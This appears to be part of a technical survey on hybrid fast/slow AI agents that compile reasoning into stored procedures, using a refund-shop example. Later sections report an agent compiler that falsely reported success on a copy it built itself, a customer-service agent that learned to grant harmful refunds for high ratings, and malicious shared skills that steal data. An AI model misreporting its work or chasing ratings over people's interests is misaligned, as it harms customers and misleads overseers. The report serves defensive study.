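Zhang extends the refund rule to robots that can ask for help at any step. The value of intervention is the chance that the fast layer is about to fail, multiplied by how much a correction would improve the result. The robot should ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking. In the refund example, a classifier with 90% confidence has a 10% chance of being wrong, and correcting an error saves 70p on average. Asking is therefore worth 7p, which is more than the 2p it costs.

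A robot that cannot tell when it is failing can ask on a fixed schedule. If each call costs $c$, a failure begins with probability $\pi$ at each step and lasts until the next call, and each failing step costs $w$, then the best number of steps between calls is about

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{w\pi}}$$

With $c = 2$, $w = 1$ and $\pi = 0.01$, the robot should ask every 20 steps. The exact interval matters little, since asking half or twice as often raises the average cost by only about 25%.

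A trigger can beat this schedule only if failures come in clusters that the robot can detect. In Zhang's simulation, a trigger gained 0.5 percentage points over a fixed schedule when failures were evenly spread, and 5.9 points when a quarter of the steps were much harder than the rest. The advantage of a trigger also depends on how long a slow update takes. In Fast-in-Slow, it takes about as long as one fast action, so a fixed schedule is hard to beat. In RoboICL, a robot system that calls a language model over the internet, a slow update takes about 1,000 times as long as a fast step.

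Failure is harder to detect early in a run than after the run has ended. Zhang used the timing of slow calls in 929 recorded RoboICL runs to predict which runs would fail. With data from whole runs, a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one 93% of the time, where chance is 50%. With only the first few decisions, this fell to 62%. Much of the apparent predictive power came from run length, because failed runs lasted longer.

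### Rewriting, ranking and undoing

Published systems let the slow layer intervene in several ways, such as refreshing a learned signal, choosing among candidate actions, or replacing the plan the fast layer is following. Zhang compared other versions on a simulated robot arm, with OpenVLA as the fast model and Qwen2.5-VL as the slow one. Zhang counted the arm as stalled if its hand had moved less than 2 centimetres in 15 steps.

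| What the slow model did | When | Successes out of 90 | Slow calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 52 | 0 |
| Rewrote the instruction | Every 50 steps | 36 | 4.8 |
| Rewrote the instruction | Every 25 steps | 39 | 9.1 |
| Rewrote the instruction | Every 10 steps | 34 | 23.8 |
| Rewrote the instruction | When the arm stalled | 43 | 10.3 |
| Rewrote it after judging that progress had stopped | Checked every 25 steps | 43 | 16.7 |
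| Ranked three possible actions | When the arm stalled | 56 | 6.4 |
| Rewrote the instruction, which reverted at the next stall | When the arm stalled | 54 | 8.0 |

The stall trigger called the slow model at the right moments. It made 55% of its calls on the three hardest tasks, compared with 38% for the schedule of one call every 25 steps. But the rewritten instructions often made the fast model perform worse. On one task, it succeeded eight times out of ten on its own, but only twice when its instructions were rewritten on a schedule.

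Ranking made little difference, and the slow model's judgement seems to have added nothing. The model picked the third action on the list 524 times out of 573. When Zhang shuffled the list, so that picking the third action was close to choosing at random, the robot succeeded 57 times. Ranking also took longer than one would expect from the number of calls, because the fast model had to simulate each candidate first. In total, it added 14.7% to the running time, compared with about 8% for rewriting at each stall and about 9% for rewriting with the undo step.

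None of these differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The harm from rewriting is much clearer on Zhang's other set of tasks, where it cut success by 42 percentage points and the undo step removed the loss. Zhang tested only one fast model, which was wrong nearly half the time on its own, so a better-matched pair might benefit from rewriting.

Given these results, the shop needs to measure $q$, the 97% in the refund rule, as the share of consulted cases that end correctly. This may be lower than the share in which the executive gives a good answer. For example, the executive may correctly recommend sending a lid when the script can only pay refunds.

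### Comparing four triggers

Besides low confidence, a hand-off can start from an impasse, a failed check or high stakes.

| Trigger | In the refund agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The classifier gives "damaged" a probability of only 0.80 | Confident mistakes |
| Impasse | No procedure splits the price of a bundle | Cases that a procedure covers but handles wrongly |
| Failed check | The order record shows delivery 90 days ago | Errors that no check covers |
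| High stakes | The message mentions an injury | Small mistakes, however common |

Low confidence is the most flexible trigger, but it depends on how well the fast layer judges its own reliability. An impasse, as used in Soar, needs no threshold, but impasses become rarer as the agent gains procedures, whether or not those procedures are good. A failed check can catch mistakes the fast layer makes with high confidence, and code can often run the check with little compute, but the check must be reliable. When Zhang's slow model judged whether the robot was making progress, it returned "no" in 89% of 798 checks, so it allowed nearly every rewrite.

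People seem to respond similarly to high stakes. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* reports that people who did not drink relied more on goal-directed control when the rewards were larger, as healthy young adults had in earlier studies. People who drank alcohol did not make this adjustment.

In the refund rule, higher stakes barely raise the threshold once it is close to the executive's accuracy, but they can justify asking someone more accurate. Suppose a member of staff costs £2 per case and is right 99.5% of the time. For a £400 coffee machine, the expected cost is £12.02 with the executive and £4 with the member of staff. The expected costs are equal for a claim of about £79, so the shop could send claims above that amount straight to a person.

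The shop can use all four triggers and hand off control when any one of them is met. Code should apply the checks and the stakes limits first, because a high confidence score should never override them.

### Interrupting a procedure and handing control back

Some triggers fire after the script has started. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and then adds, "The steam scalded my hand." A small program that watches incoming messages sets a stop marker in working memory. The script checks for the marker before each step, so if it is still comparing dates when the marker is set, it stops before paying the refund.

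If the script has already sent the payment request, stopping will not bring the money back. The script should wait for the payment service to reply, record the result and only then stop. The executive can then see that the customer has received £35 but no reply. Working memory should also record which layer owns the case, and the script must give up ownership before the executive acts. Otherwise both layers could reply to the customer.

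Once the executive has passed the injury report to staff, it can finish the case itself or hand it back to the script at a named step. By then the facts may have changed, so the script should recheck the conditions for the remaining steps before it continues. Soar returns control automatically when a substate ends. The refund agent needs an explicit condition for returning control, such as "injury reported, refund still due". Without one, the executive may keep handling routine steps that the script could do with almost no computation.

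Any special instruction from the executive should also end once it has served its purpose. In Zhang's test with the undo step, the robot went back to its original instruction after 840 of 848 rewrites, which prevented most of the harm. But the robot also kept switching between the two instructions. A refund case could pass back and forth between the layers in the same way, because the classifier will still have low confidence on the same message after the executive has dealt with it. The executive should record which trigger it has resolved, so the script can ignore that trigger for the rest of the case unless the customer sends something new.

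## Turning repeated reasoning into stored procedures

Once the executive hands a case back, the script can finish it, but the next similar case will go to the executive again. If customers keep returning half of a discounted bundle, the executive has to work out the split from scratch every time. To avoid this, the agent can compile the executive's solution into a stored procedure.

*Voyager* (2023), an early language-model agent that did something like this, played Minecraft and saved working code in a growing library of skills. It improved each program using feedback from the game, error messages and its own checks, and it could use the library in a new Minecraft world. But a language model still called the skills, so using them still required reasoning. Newer systems try to run the stored procedure with little or no help from a model.

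### From one solved case to a procedure

Suppose the executive has just settled the bundle refund described earlier, in which a £35 kettle and a £40 toaster cost £60 together and the kettle arrived cracked. It proposed £35, found that the policy ruled this out, searched for a discount code that did not exist, worked out £28, paid it and wrote a reply. The agent could compile this run in nine steps:

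1. **Notice that the task recurs.** The shop has had 12 bundle refunds this month (an illustrative figure, like the others in this example).
2. **Record a run.** The record holds each tool call with its inputs, result and any error.
3. **Remove dead ends.** The £35 proposal and the search for a discount code go.
4. **Replace particular values with named inputs.** The £60 becomes "bundle price", and the £35 becomes "separate price of the damaged item".
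5. **Turn fixed steps into code.** Code fetches the order, multiplies the bundle price by the item's share of the separate prices, and pays.
6. **Leave judgments to the model.** A model still decides which item the customer's photograph shows and how to answer an angry message.
7. **Replay.** The new procedure runs on the recorded case in a test copy of the shop's systems.
8. **Admit.** The procedure enters the library only if the replay refunds £28 and changes the right records.
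9. **Keep a way back.** The executive and the written policy stay available in case a step fails.

Step 4 is difficult because a single run does not show which values will change next time. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a language model compile recorded runs of three tasks in simulated phone apps into workflows. Like AnyS1, their system divides a workflow into code, choices from a list and open-ended generation. They tested each workflow on ten new cases. When compiled from one recorded run, the workflow for moving an alarm succeeded in four cases and the workflow for deleting old songs succeeded in two, because the compiler had treated details of that run, such as the direction in which the alarm moved, as fixed. When compiled from three runs, both succeeded in all ten. Three runs will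 not always be enough, because the new cases had different data but only instructions that already appeared somewhere in the recordings.

A description of the request can supply information missing from a single run, such as which parts of the task vary. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) compiled data-analysis tasks into programs that call a model only at fixed points. Programs written from a run alone worked on the original case but failed on some new ones. Programs written from the request template, which marks the parts that vary, solved all 108 new cases, with or without a recorded run. Adding the run reduced model calls from 1.8 to 1.5 per task.

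A successful run can also contain a shortcut that happened to work. One task in Sabouri and colleagues' study required comparing percentage growth, but the recorded run compared totals, which gave the same answer that time. A written skill based on the run kept the shortcut, and an agent using the skill got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for an agent with no skill. The compiler caught the mistake when the researchers asked it to plan before writing the program.

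### Replaying a procedure before keeping it

The replay has to use the real system or a faithful copy. In an early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler built its own copy of the music artist data from the recordings, ran the workflow on that copy and reported that the workflow succeeded. They then added a rule that every value must come from the real system.

A program can also run to its last step without doing the job. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that compiles successful runs on a phone, desktop or website into programs that check the screen before each action. One program filled in a new contact's details and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. The agent therefore resets the environment, replays each new program and keeps it only if a separate evaluator confirms the result.

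With this check, PreAct solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks on its second pass than on its first. Without it, PreAct solved 1.4 fewer because it reused faulty programs. On 12 web tasks, the check rejected about 83% of programs. At first, PreAct had nothing to run for the tasks whose programs were rejected, and it solved only 2 tasks on the second pass. When it instead sent those tasks to the full agent, it solved 6.25 on average, close to the 7.25 it solved on the first pass.

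PreAct's replay performs the whole task again, so in a live shop it would pay the customer another £28. The shop needs a test payment service, or a replay that stops just before the payment. Some tasks may not be suitable for compiling at all. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a compiler that looks for common structure in groups of recorded runs. It rejected one task because the recordings did not establish how to carry out an irreversible step. It cut another task, a money request, from 34 tool calls to 11, and the compiled version passed 15 of 21 tests.

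### How SkillCache compiles a run

SkillCache, a system from November 2026, covers most of the nine steps but relies on a person or another program to notice that a task recurs. It starts from a skill, whose written instructions the agent would otherwise read and interpret for every request.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away*, first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the programs in advance from only the request and the skill, without a recorded run. On 84 tasks, running the programs typically took 0.71 times as many tokens as using the skill directly, but compiling and running them once took 1.24 times as many. In 32 tasks a program visibly failed, and the ratio there was 1.34. In ten others a program returned a wrong answer without reporting an error, and nine of those tasks scored zero.

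Written instructions often leave out details that a program needs. A refund skill might include a step to check the delivery date without naming the database field, so the compiler has to guess. Reusing the program does not always make up for a bad guess. On 30 of the 84 tasks, the programs used more tokens than the skill even without counting the tokens used for compiling, so no amount of reuse would have saved tokens.

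SkillCache therefore lets the agent complete one request with the ordinary skill and then gives the record to a compiler, which is another language-model agent. The compiler produces a "capsule" containing programs, written instructions for any steps that need judgment, and a list of named values that pass between them. It reuses code that worked and drops failed exploration. Before SkillCache admits the capsule, it applies three checks, none of which calls a model:

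- **Structure.** Every step must refer to a program that exists, and any value that a program produces must be ready before another program reads it.
- **Build.** Each program must pass a syntax or build check in a fresh copy of the task's environment.
- **Replay.** The programs run in order on the original request. If one fails, SkillCache notes the error, fills in the recorded output and continues, so that one replay can reveal several faults.

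The compiler has three attempts to produce a capsule that passes. If all three fail, SkillCache tries to generate a written procedure without programs. If that also fails, later requests use the original skill.

These checks establish that the programs run, but not that their answers are right. Ni and colleagues withheld the benchmark's grader from the compiler because an agent in real use may not have one. In their first series with Sonnet, only 44 of the 87 original runs succeeded, so about half of the capsules came from failed runs. A shop that can check the refund against the order should add that check before admitting any capsule.

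### Running a capsule and recovering from failures

When a matching request arrives, the model reads the values it needs from the request and starts a small control program, which runs the capsule's programs one after another and passes results between them. The control program returns control to the model only if a value is missing, a step needs judgment or a program fails.

SkillCache counts a program as failed if it stops with an error twice, runs out of time or fails to return a required value. The model then does that one step with its ordinary tools, and the control program continues with the next. For example, if the order lookup failed during a bundle refund, the model would find the order and the code would still calculate the £28. Among 481 runs with complete records, the control program handed a failed step back to the model in only 11.

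Recovery can take more model calls than starting afresh. In one task, the agent had to download economic data for Georgia and build a model in a workbook. Two of the capsule's programs failed, and a third detected an implausible value in the result. The agent made 104 model calls, compared with 53 in the original run, and both runs scored zero.

### What SkillCache saved

Ni and colleagues tested SkillCache on 87 tasks, including office work, software engineering and science. The table gives averages per task over three series of runs, excluding compilation.

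| | Sonnet 4.6, original run | Sonnet 4.6, with capsule | Opus 4.8, original run | Opus 4.8, with capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,313,000 | 247,000 | 1,063,000 | 273,000 |
| Cost | $0.90 | $0.17 | $1.21 | $0.30 |
| Seconds | 372 | 103 | 373 | 113 |
| Model calls | 23.6 | 5.6 | 20.9 | 6.7 |
| Score (0 to 1) | 0.538 | 0.546 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

Token use fell by 81% with Sonnet and 74% with Opus. Simpler kinds of memory saved less. Putting the record of the original run into the prompt saved 54% and 49%, and a written procedure saved 67% and 52%. Part of the difference comes from the control program, since the savings were only 74% and 68% when the model had to call each of the capsule's programs itself.

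Replay was also worthwhile. When it led to a different capsule, the final version used 59% fewer tokens with Sonnet, and 36% fewer with Opus, than the first candidate to pass the other two checks. Scores rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The main weakness of these results is that the later run repeats exactly the same request on the same data. A real shop would rarely receive the same refund request twice, and a program that always returned £28 would pass this test.

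Ni and colleagues therefore made 66 altered requests from 24 of the tasks the agent had originally solved. Some had new wording, some had different file names, and 23 had new data or parameters that made the old answer wrong. For those 23, capsules still cut token use by 82% with Sonnet and 72% with Opus. The average score rose from 0.81 to 0.83 with Sonnet and from 0.88 to 0.93 with Opus. However, three Sonnet capsules had a value from the original request written into their code and gave wrong answers. The replay had not exposed the fault because it used the original values. These tests are better evidence for the shop than the main result is, though they cover few tasks and leave out those the agent originally failed. In every test, Ni and colleagues supplied the right capsule, so the agent never had to find it in a library.

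A model can also use capsules made by another model. With capsules made by Opus, three open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3) used 72–81% fewer tokens, and their scores rose by 0.16 to 0.25, almost to Opus's level. Since the requests were again the same, the weaker models may have gained largely by rerunning Opus's solutions. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score also rose on the 23 requests with new data, from 0.60 to 0.87. An expensive model could therefore work out a procedure for a cheaper one to run.

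### When a procedure pays for itself

García-Carrasco and colleagues give a simple rule for whether to compile. If building the procedure costs $C$, the full agent costs $a$ per case and the procedure costs $r$, the procedure pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{C}{a-r}$$

uses. Suppose the executive spends 4p on each bundle refund, the procedure would spend 0.5p, and compiling and testing it costs 70p. Each use saves 3.5p, so the procedure breaks even after 20 uses.

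Now suppose the procedure fails on a fraction $f$ of cases, and that the executive then has to do the whole case again, at an additional cost $h$ for working out what the procedure had already done. The break-even point becomes

$$n = \frac{C}{a - r - f(a+h)}$$

| Procedure | Average cost per case | Saving per case | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 0.5p | 3.5p | 20 |
| Fails on 30%, with no extra recovery cost | 1.7p | 2.3p | 31 |
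| Fails on 30%, with 3p extra for recovery | 2.6p | 1.4p | 50 |
| Gives a wrong refund on 30%, costing £1 each to put right | 30.5p | None | Never |

A procedure that fails visibly on 30% of cases can still be worth having if the shop uses it often, but not if it pays the wrong amount without warning. At £1 per mistake, the saving disappears once the procedure makes 3.5 more mistakes per 100 cases than the executive. This resembles the utility problem in older learning systems, except that here the extra cost comes mostly from recovery and mistakes rather than from applying the learned rules.

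Published break-even points vary widely. The three phone-app workflows broke even after 31, 41 and 50 uses. Those figures include the cost of the recorded runs, which in a shop would be real cases that the agent had to handle anyway. Counting only the cost of compiling lowers them to 13, 27 and 32. SkillCache recovered its compiling cost much sooner, after 1.1 uses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus across all tasks, because an original run cost about as much as compiling it. In the phone-app study, a run cost less than half a cent.

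Reducing the cost of building a procedure, or choosing tasks that recur more often, is more useful than making the procedure cheaper to run. The phone-app workflows cost at most about 2% as much per run as the agent, so even free ones would break even at almost the same point.

### Tri-Spirit's habit compiler

SkillCache compiles after a single run. Tri-Spirit, a design from April 2026, waits until a task looks like a habit. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking AI Hardware*, divides an agent among different kinds of hardware:

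| Layer | Where it runs | Time it takes | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | A large model in the cloud | Seconds to minutes | Long-term goals and planning |
| Agent | A model with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the device | Milliseconds to seconds | Breaking tasks into steps and scheduling them |
| Reflex | Simple programs with no language model | Microseconds to milliseconds | Sensor readings, quick responses and compiled habits |

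The Super and Agent layers share the executive's work, and the Reflex layer is the fast layer. The Agent layer gives each kind of task a habit score:

$$S = 0.4f + 0.3c + 0.3s$$

Here $f$ is how often the task occurs, $c$ is how regular the intervals between occurrences are, and $s$ is how similar the circumstances are, each on an adjusted scale. A task with a score above 0.75 goes to the habit compiler. If bundle refunds scored 0.9 for frequency, 0.3 for regularity and 0.9 for similarity, their overall score would be 0.72, so the agent would keep reasoning about them. Regular timing has little to do with whether a refund is safe to automate, though it may help identify a person's morning routine. The score also leaves out whether past runs succeeded.

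The compiler works in four phases:

1. **Detection.** The Agent layer finds a task with a high enough score in its recent records.
2. **Abstraction.** It lines up several runs, keeps their common sequence of actions and leaves slots for the values that vary.
3. **Compilation.** It turns the sequence into a lookup table or a finite-state machine, a program that chooses each action from its current state and the circumstances.
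4. **Deployment and monitoring.** The Reflex layer runs the result. If circumstances change too much, the agent withdraws the habit and returns to reasoning (how agents detect this is a subject for the next section).

### What the Tri-Spirit simulation measured

Chen tested the design by simulating 2,000 tasks and reports that it cut the average time per task by 75.6%, compared with sending everything to the cloud. Nearly all of that figure can be worked out from the assumptions. The simulation assigned average times of 5.5 milliseconds to the Reflex layer, 2.1 to a compiled habit, 155 to the Agent layer and 1,920 to the Super layer. Their shares of the tasks were 45.6%, 10.0%, 22.1% and 22.4%, so the expected average is

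$$0.456(5.5) + 0.100(2.1) + 0.221(155) + 0.224(1920) \approx 467$$

milliseconds, which is 75.7% less than 1,920. The simulated times were about 12% higher for both systems (523 and 2,146 milliseconds), which leaves the percentage almost unchanged. The shares depend on the mix of tasks, and Chen made 60% of them simple and urgent. If twice as many tasks needed the cloud and half as many went to the Reflex layer, the saving would fall to about 53%.

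Chen's own tests of individual components support this reading. Assigning tasks to layers at random, in the same proportions, gave the same average time. Removing habits added only 10 milliseconds. Every task Chen labelled as repeated ran at habit speed from the start, so the simulation did not test whether the compiler could produce a working habit.

The simulation also did not measure the quality of the results, which Chen leaves to future work. This is a serious gap because the only reason to use the cloud is that it might do some tasks better. The device's own model could have handled every task in an average of 179 milliseconds, about a third of Tri-Spirit's time.

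The paper also defines urgency in two opposite ways. Tasks with tighter deadlines have higher urgency numbers in the routing section but lower ones in the simulation section. The routing rule sends simple tasks with low numbers to the Reflex layer and those with the highest numbers to the cloud. Under the routing section's definition, the most urgent tasks would therefore go to the slowest layer. The simulation's definition is the one to use when building the system.

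### Comparison with Soar and ACT-R

Soar's chunking and ACT-R's production compilation answer the same three questions as these newer systems, but in different ways.

| System | What triggers learning | What it generalises | What must happen before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | A substate produces a result | Values that the reasoning did not depend on | Nothing |
| ACT-R | Two rules fire in succession | Values that the two rules already treated as variables | The same rule forms again many times |
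| SkillCache | The agent completes a request with a skill | Values from the request or its files | Structure check, build check and replay |
| PreAct | The full agent succeeds at a task | Values it typed during the run | Replay and a separate check of the result |
| Tri-Spirit | The habit score passes 0.75 | Values that vary between runs | Confidence, risk and rule checks |

Soar learns only after an impasse, whereas SkillCache compiles any completed run, even if the task was easy or won't recur. Tri-Spirit's score is at least meant to predict recurrence, which matters under the break-even rule.

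Soar also has better evidence about what to generalise because it can trace its own reasoning. A language-model compiler has only the actions and their results, so it must infer why a value mattered. A single recorded run doesn't show whether £60 is the price of this bundle or a fixed price for all bundles. Tri-Spirit compares several runs to settle such questions, and Sabouri and colleagues used the request template.

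The difference in trust makes sense given what each system compiles. Laird notes that in both Soar and ACT-R, compilation removes intermediate reasoning and memory retrievals but not interactions with the environment. A learned rule may therefore lead to a bad choice, but it does not contain a series of actions in the environment. SkillCache and PreAct store these series, so a new procedure could fetch an order, pay a refund and close the case before anyone notices a mistake.

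The shop could adopt ACT-R's cautious approach by having the new procedure work out each bundle refund without paying it, then comparing its answer with the executive's. Twenty matches in a row would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%. Silent mistakes cancel the saving at an error rate of 3.5%, and the shop would need 85 matches in a row to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The trial would add about 43p to the cost of building the procedure and raise the break-even point from 20 uses to 33. It would also last seven months at 12 bundle refunds a month, so the shop should start with old cases for which it already knows the right refund.

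## Finding and repairing faulty procedures

A stored procedure that has matched the executive 85 times in a row can still suddenly start making mistakes. Suppose the shop changes its policy on 1 June (the case and figures are illustrative). The kettle's maker now supplies free lids, so a customer whose lid arrived cracked gets a new one, and the shop gives refunds only for damage to the kettle itself. This change could cause five kinds of fault.

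| Fault | Cause | Visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | The script still pays £35 for a cracked lid | Refunds for lids continue after 1 June | Withdraw the script and compile a new one from cases decided under the new policy |
| Applied too widely | The new script sends a kettle lid whenever any lid is cracked, even a slow cooker's | Second complaints cluster on one product | Add a product check to the script's conditions |
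| Wrong answer without an error | The warehouse system accepts an order for a lid that is out of stock, and the script closes the case | Customers write again although the log shows only successes | Close the case only when a parcel has left |
| Learned from a lucky run | The executive guessed the lid size, guessed right, and the compiler kept the guess | The script works for one kettle model and fails for others | Compile from several runs and test other models |
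| Altered by an attacker | Someone edits the script so that refunds go to another account | The file differs from the approved version | Stop the script, restore the approved version, replace its passwords and recheck its past cases |

These faults can occur without an error message. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a skill can remain "syntactically valid while becoming operationally wrong". The old refund script, for example, still finds the order, checks the date and pays, as it did in May.

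### Human action slips

The outdated refund resembles the capture errors described earlier, in which a strong habit takes over a similar task. The psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of such slips, which he called "strong but wrong" actions. They typically happened when the task was practised, the person was thinking about something else, and the plan differed from the usual one. The refund agent meets all three conditions on 1 June, because the script is well practised, the executive is not involved, and the policy has changed. The script needs a check just before it pays, just as a driver going somewhere unusual needs to concentrate at the junction where the routes divide.

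Donald Norman also described slips in which a person does the right thing to the wrong object, such as putting the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup of the same size. A script that sends kettle lids to owners of slow cookers makes a similar mistake. James Reason distinguished misusing a good rule from using a bad one, and the two need different repairs. Sending a lid is a good rule for kettles, so the shop should narrow the conditions under which the rule applies. Paying £35 for a cracked lid is now a bad rule, and narrowing its conditions would not fix it.

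People often catch their own slips because the result does not match what they intended. William James's diner, who undressed for bed instead of dressing for dinner, would soon have remembered dinner. A script compares its result with the intended one only if someone programs it to.

### What drift detection catches

A skill "drifts" when the services, file formats or rules it relies on change and it does not. *SoK* (2026), another survey, reports that current systems largely lack any way to detect this before a failure. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called SkillGuard to do so. It lists the web addresses, version numbers, settings and similar details that a skill mentions, and a language model marks the ones the skill depends on. SkillGuard raises an alarm only if one of those has changed. For example, it would report a new address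 for the payment service but ignore a moved blog post that is linked in a comment.

Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 880 before-and-after pairs, 281 with real drift and 599 without. It raised no false alarms on the 599, whereas a simple program that checked every detail had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard found 76% of known drifts with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. In a live scan of 49 skills, without information about what had changed, it flagged 12 of the 22 skills already known to be stale. It also flagged two that had seemed up to date but were stale.

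Knowing what has changed makes repair much easier. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, it repaired 10% of cases in one attempt. A plain description of the change raised this to 60%, and SkillGuard's record of the broken dependency raised it to 78%, although the difference between 60% and 78% was not statistically significant. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared and the old one was gone, which does not prove that the skill worked. All three attempts to repair a changed login method failed.

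SkillGuard covers eight kinds of drift, all of them technical. The shop's change of policy doesn't move a web address or rename a database field, so a monitor of this kind would miss it. The policy's version number would reveal the change if somebody updates the number. If staff start sending lids before anyone rewrites the policy, there is no new version to detect.

Rerunning procedures is a broader check. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a system that reruns each skill on fixed tasks and retires it if its success rate stays well below the rate it had when it entered the library. This can expose a change that nobody thought to monitor. But the tasks' expected answers have to be updated when the policy changes. If the shop's tasks still list £35 as the right answer for a cracked lid, the outdated script will pass and a corrected one will fail.

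### Lucky runs and the mistakes that follow

Drift detection detects only changes in behaviour, so it cannot find a fault that was there from the start. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases and customer ratings, and tested its safety every ten rounds for 100 rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From round 60 it was suddenly much less safe, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings.

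That agent used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, but stronger models had the same problem. Shao and colleagues also gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prepared memories in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often copied actions that had earned good feedback in the memories, even when those actions harmed the customer or the business. None did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of this behavior from 71.8% to 51.4%.

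A customer's rating is therefore a poor reason to compile a run. The shop should check the run against its own policy and compare it with other runs of the same task. It should also find faults quickly, because a faulty procedure can affect later ones. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that once an agent had saved an incorrect skill, the error often recurred in later tasks. When the shop finds a bad script, it should also check any scripts the agent built from it.

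### Retiring and repairing

A procedure can stop being useful even after a long record of success. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that gave each skill one of four states: trial, active, stable or retired. An agent had to return a stable skill to the active state before retiring it, so a short run of bad luck was not enough to remove it. Of 318 retired skills, 57.2% had once been stable. The agents' models were still learning, and advice that helped a model early in training could hinder it later. A team that moves its executive to a new model should therefore retest its written skills.

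Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Gain* that an agent can succeed about as often without a skill as with it, either because the model no longer needs the skill or because it fails both ways. In the second case the skill needs repair, and retiring it hides the problem. They tested 1,251 skills with four models. A rule that retired any skill that made a difference of less than 10 percentage points removed between 57.5% and 65.4% of the skills for which scores were low both with and without the skill.

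The proposed alternative is to retire a skill only if the model scores at least 80% without it and another model does better with it on the same task, which shows that the task tests the skill. On a separate benchmark, deleting the 18 skills that this rule selected made no measurable difference, while deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. But the benchmark did not show that the new rule was better than the old one. For 37% of skills, the verdict was not the same for all four models, so a decision made for one model may be wrong for another.

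A compiled script needs a different rule because the executive could always do the same job, only with more time and computation. The shop should retire the script when the harm from its mistakes and the work of maintaining it outweigh what it saves.

Repairs can also introduce faults. *SKILL-KD* (2026) reports that repeated edits made skills worse because some fitted a rule to the latest case, some added incidental details, and some overwrote steps that had worked. The shop can guard against all three by rerunning old cases after every edit. *Selm* (2026) describes a stricter check, which allows a change only if it improves the whole library's score on a set of test tasks.

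The reason a procedure was retired should determine whether it may return. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bars harmful skills permanently but lets the agent relearn a skill that its model had outgrown and then forgotten. The refund script needs a third option, because a customer who bought a kettle in May may still be entitled to the old terms. The shop should keep the script but restrict it to orders placed before 1 June.

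### The security of shared skills

Many agents load skills written by strangers, and estimates of the danger vary widely. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, but *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) looked for deliberate harm. It started with 98,380 skills, ran the suspicious ones, and had two researchers review the results. It confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 skills, or 0.16%, were malicious.

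Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 agent skills and found that the automatic scanners of three marketplaces flagged 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% of their skills. When they checked whether 2,887 of the flagged cases made sense within the surrounding software project, only 15 of those cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check could miss some malicious skills, because an attacker could write a convincing project around them.

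Scanners also miss real attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills from seven registries. Of these, 262 were previously unreported and came from three registries that already had security checks. Most of the 400 tried to steal data. A harmless skill can become dangerous later. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned projects that outsiders could have taken over and used to change 121 listed skills.

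The shop should therefore keep its own copy of any shared skill, record a digital fingerprint of the approved version, and refuse to run a file that does not match. It should also limit what the skill may do. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a skill may run only if the current task permits every tool it uses. If a refund skill has no access to a tool for changing a customer's bank details, an altered version cannot change them.

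Asking a language model to inspect a skill helps less. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when told to judge the project's safety first. Current models may do better, but an inspection that depends so much on the wording of a request should not be the only defence.

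### Does a procedure inherit the safety of its runs?

Because the executive has already reasoned through every action, a procedure compiled from a safe run should also be safe, provided that it keeps every check and the next case resembles the recorded one in everything that made the run safe. Using a script also prevents some errors. A persuasive customer cannot get a script to skip its date check, and the script will not produce a made-up refund amount.

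New inputs break the first assumption. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, for which they could create and save a tool. They then gave the agents a similar task with input that might be dangerous. Across eight models from 2024 and 2025, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of all cases, the saved tool had a flaw that had done no harm the first time because nothing exploited it. In the other 31.0%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new input required. Agents that wrote fresh code for the second task might have made some of the same mistakes, so reuse may not account for all the unsafe cases.

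Compiling can also drop a check that the original run included. For example, the executive may have seen in a customer's photograph that only the lid was cracked. If it made no separate tool call for this check, the record contains nothing for the compiler to copy. Soar's learned rules can lose checks in a similar way, as described earlier.

Rare cases may never appear in the trial runs. If one request in 500 mentions an injury, there is an 84% chance that 85 trial runs will include no such request, but the agent will receive about 20 of them in its next 10,000 requests.

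Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that the usual case for an agent's safety, that its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised, covers only a single episode. But a stored procedure carries a decision into later episodes, where the prices, permissions or policy may have changed.

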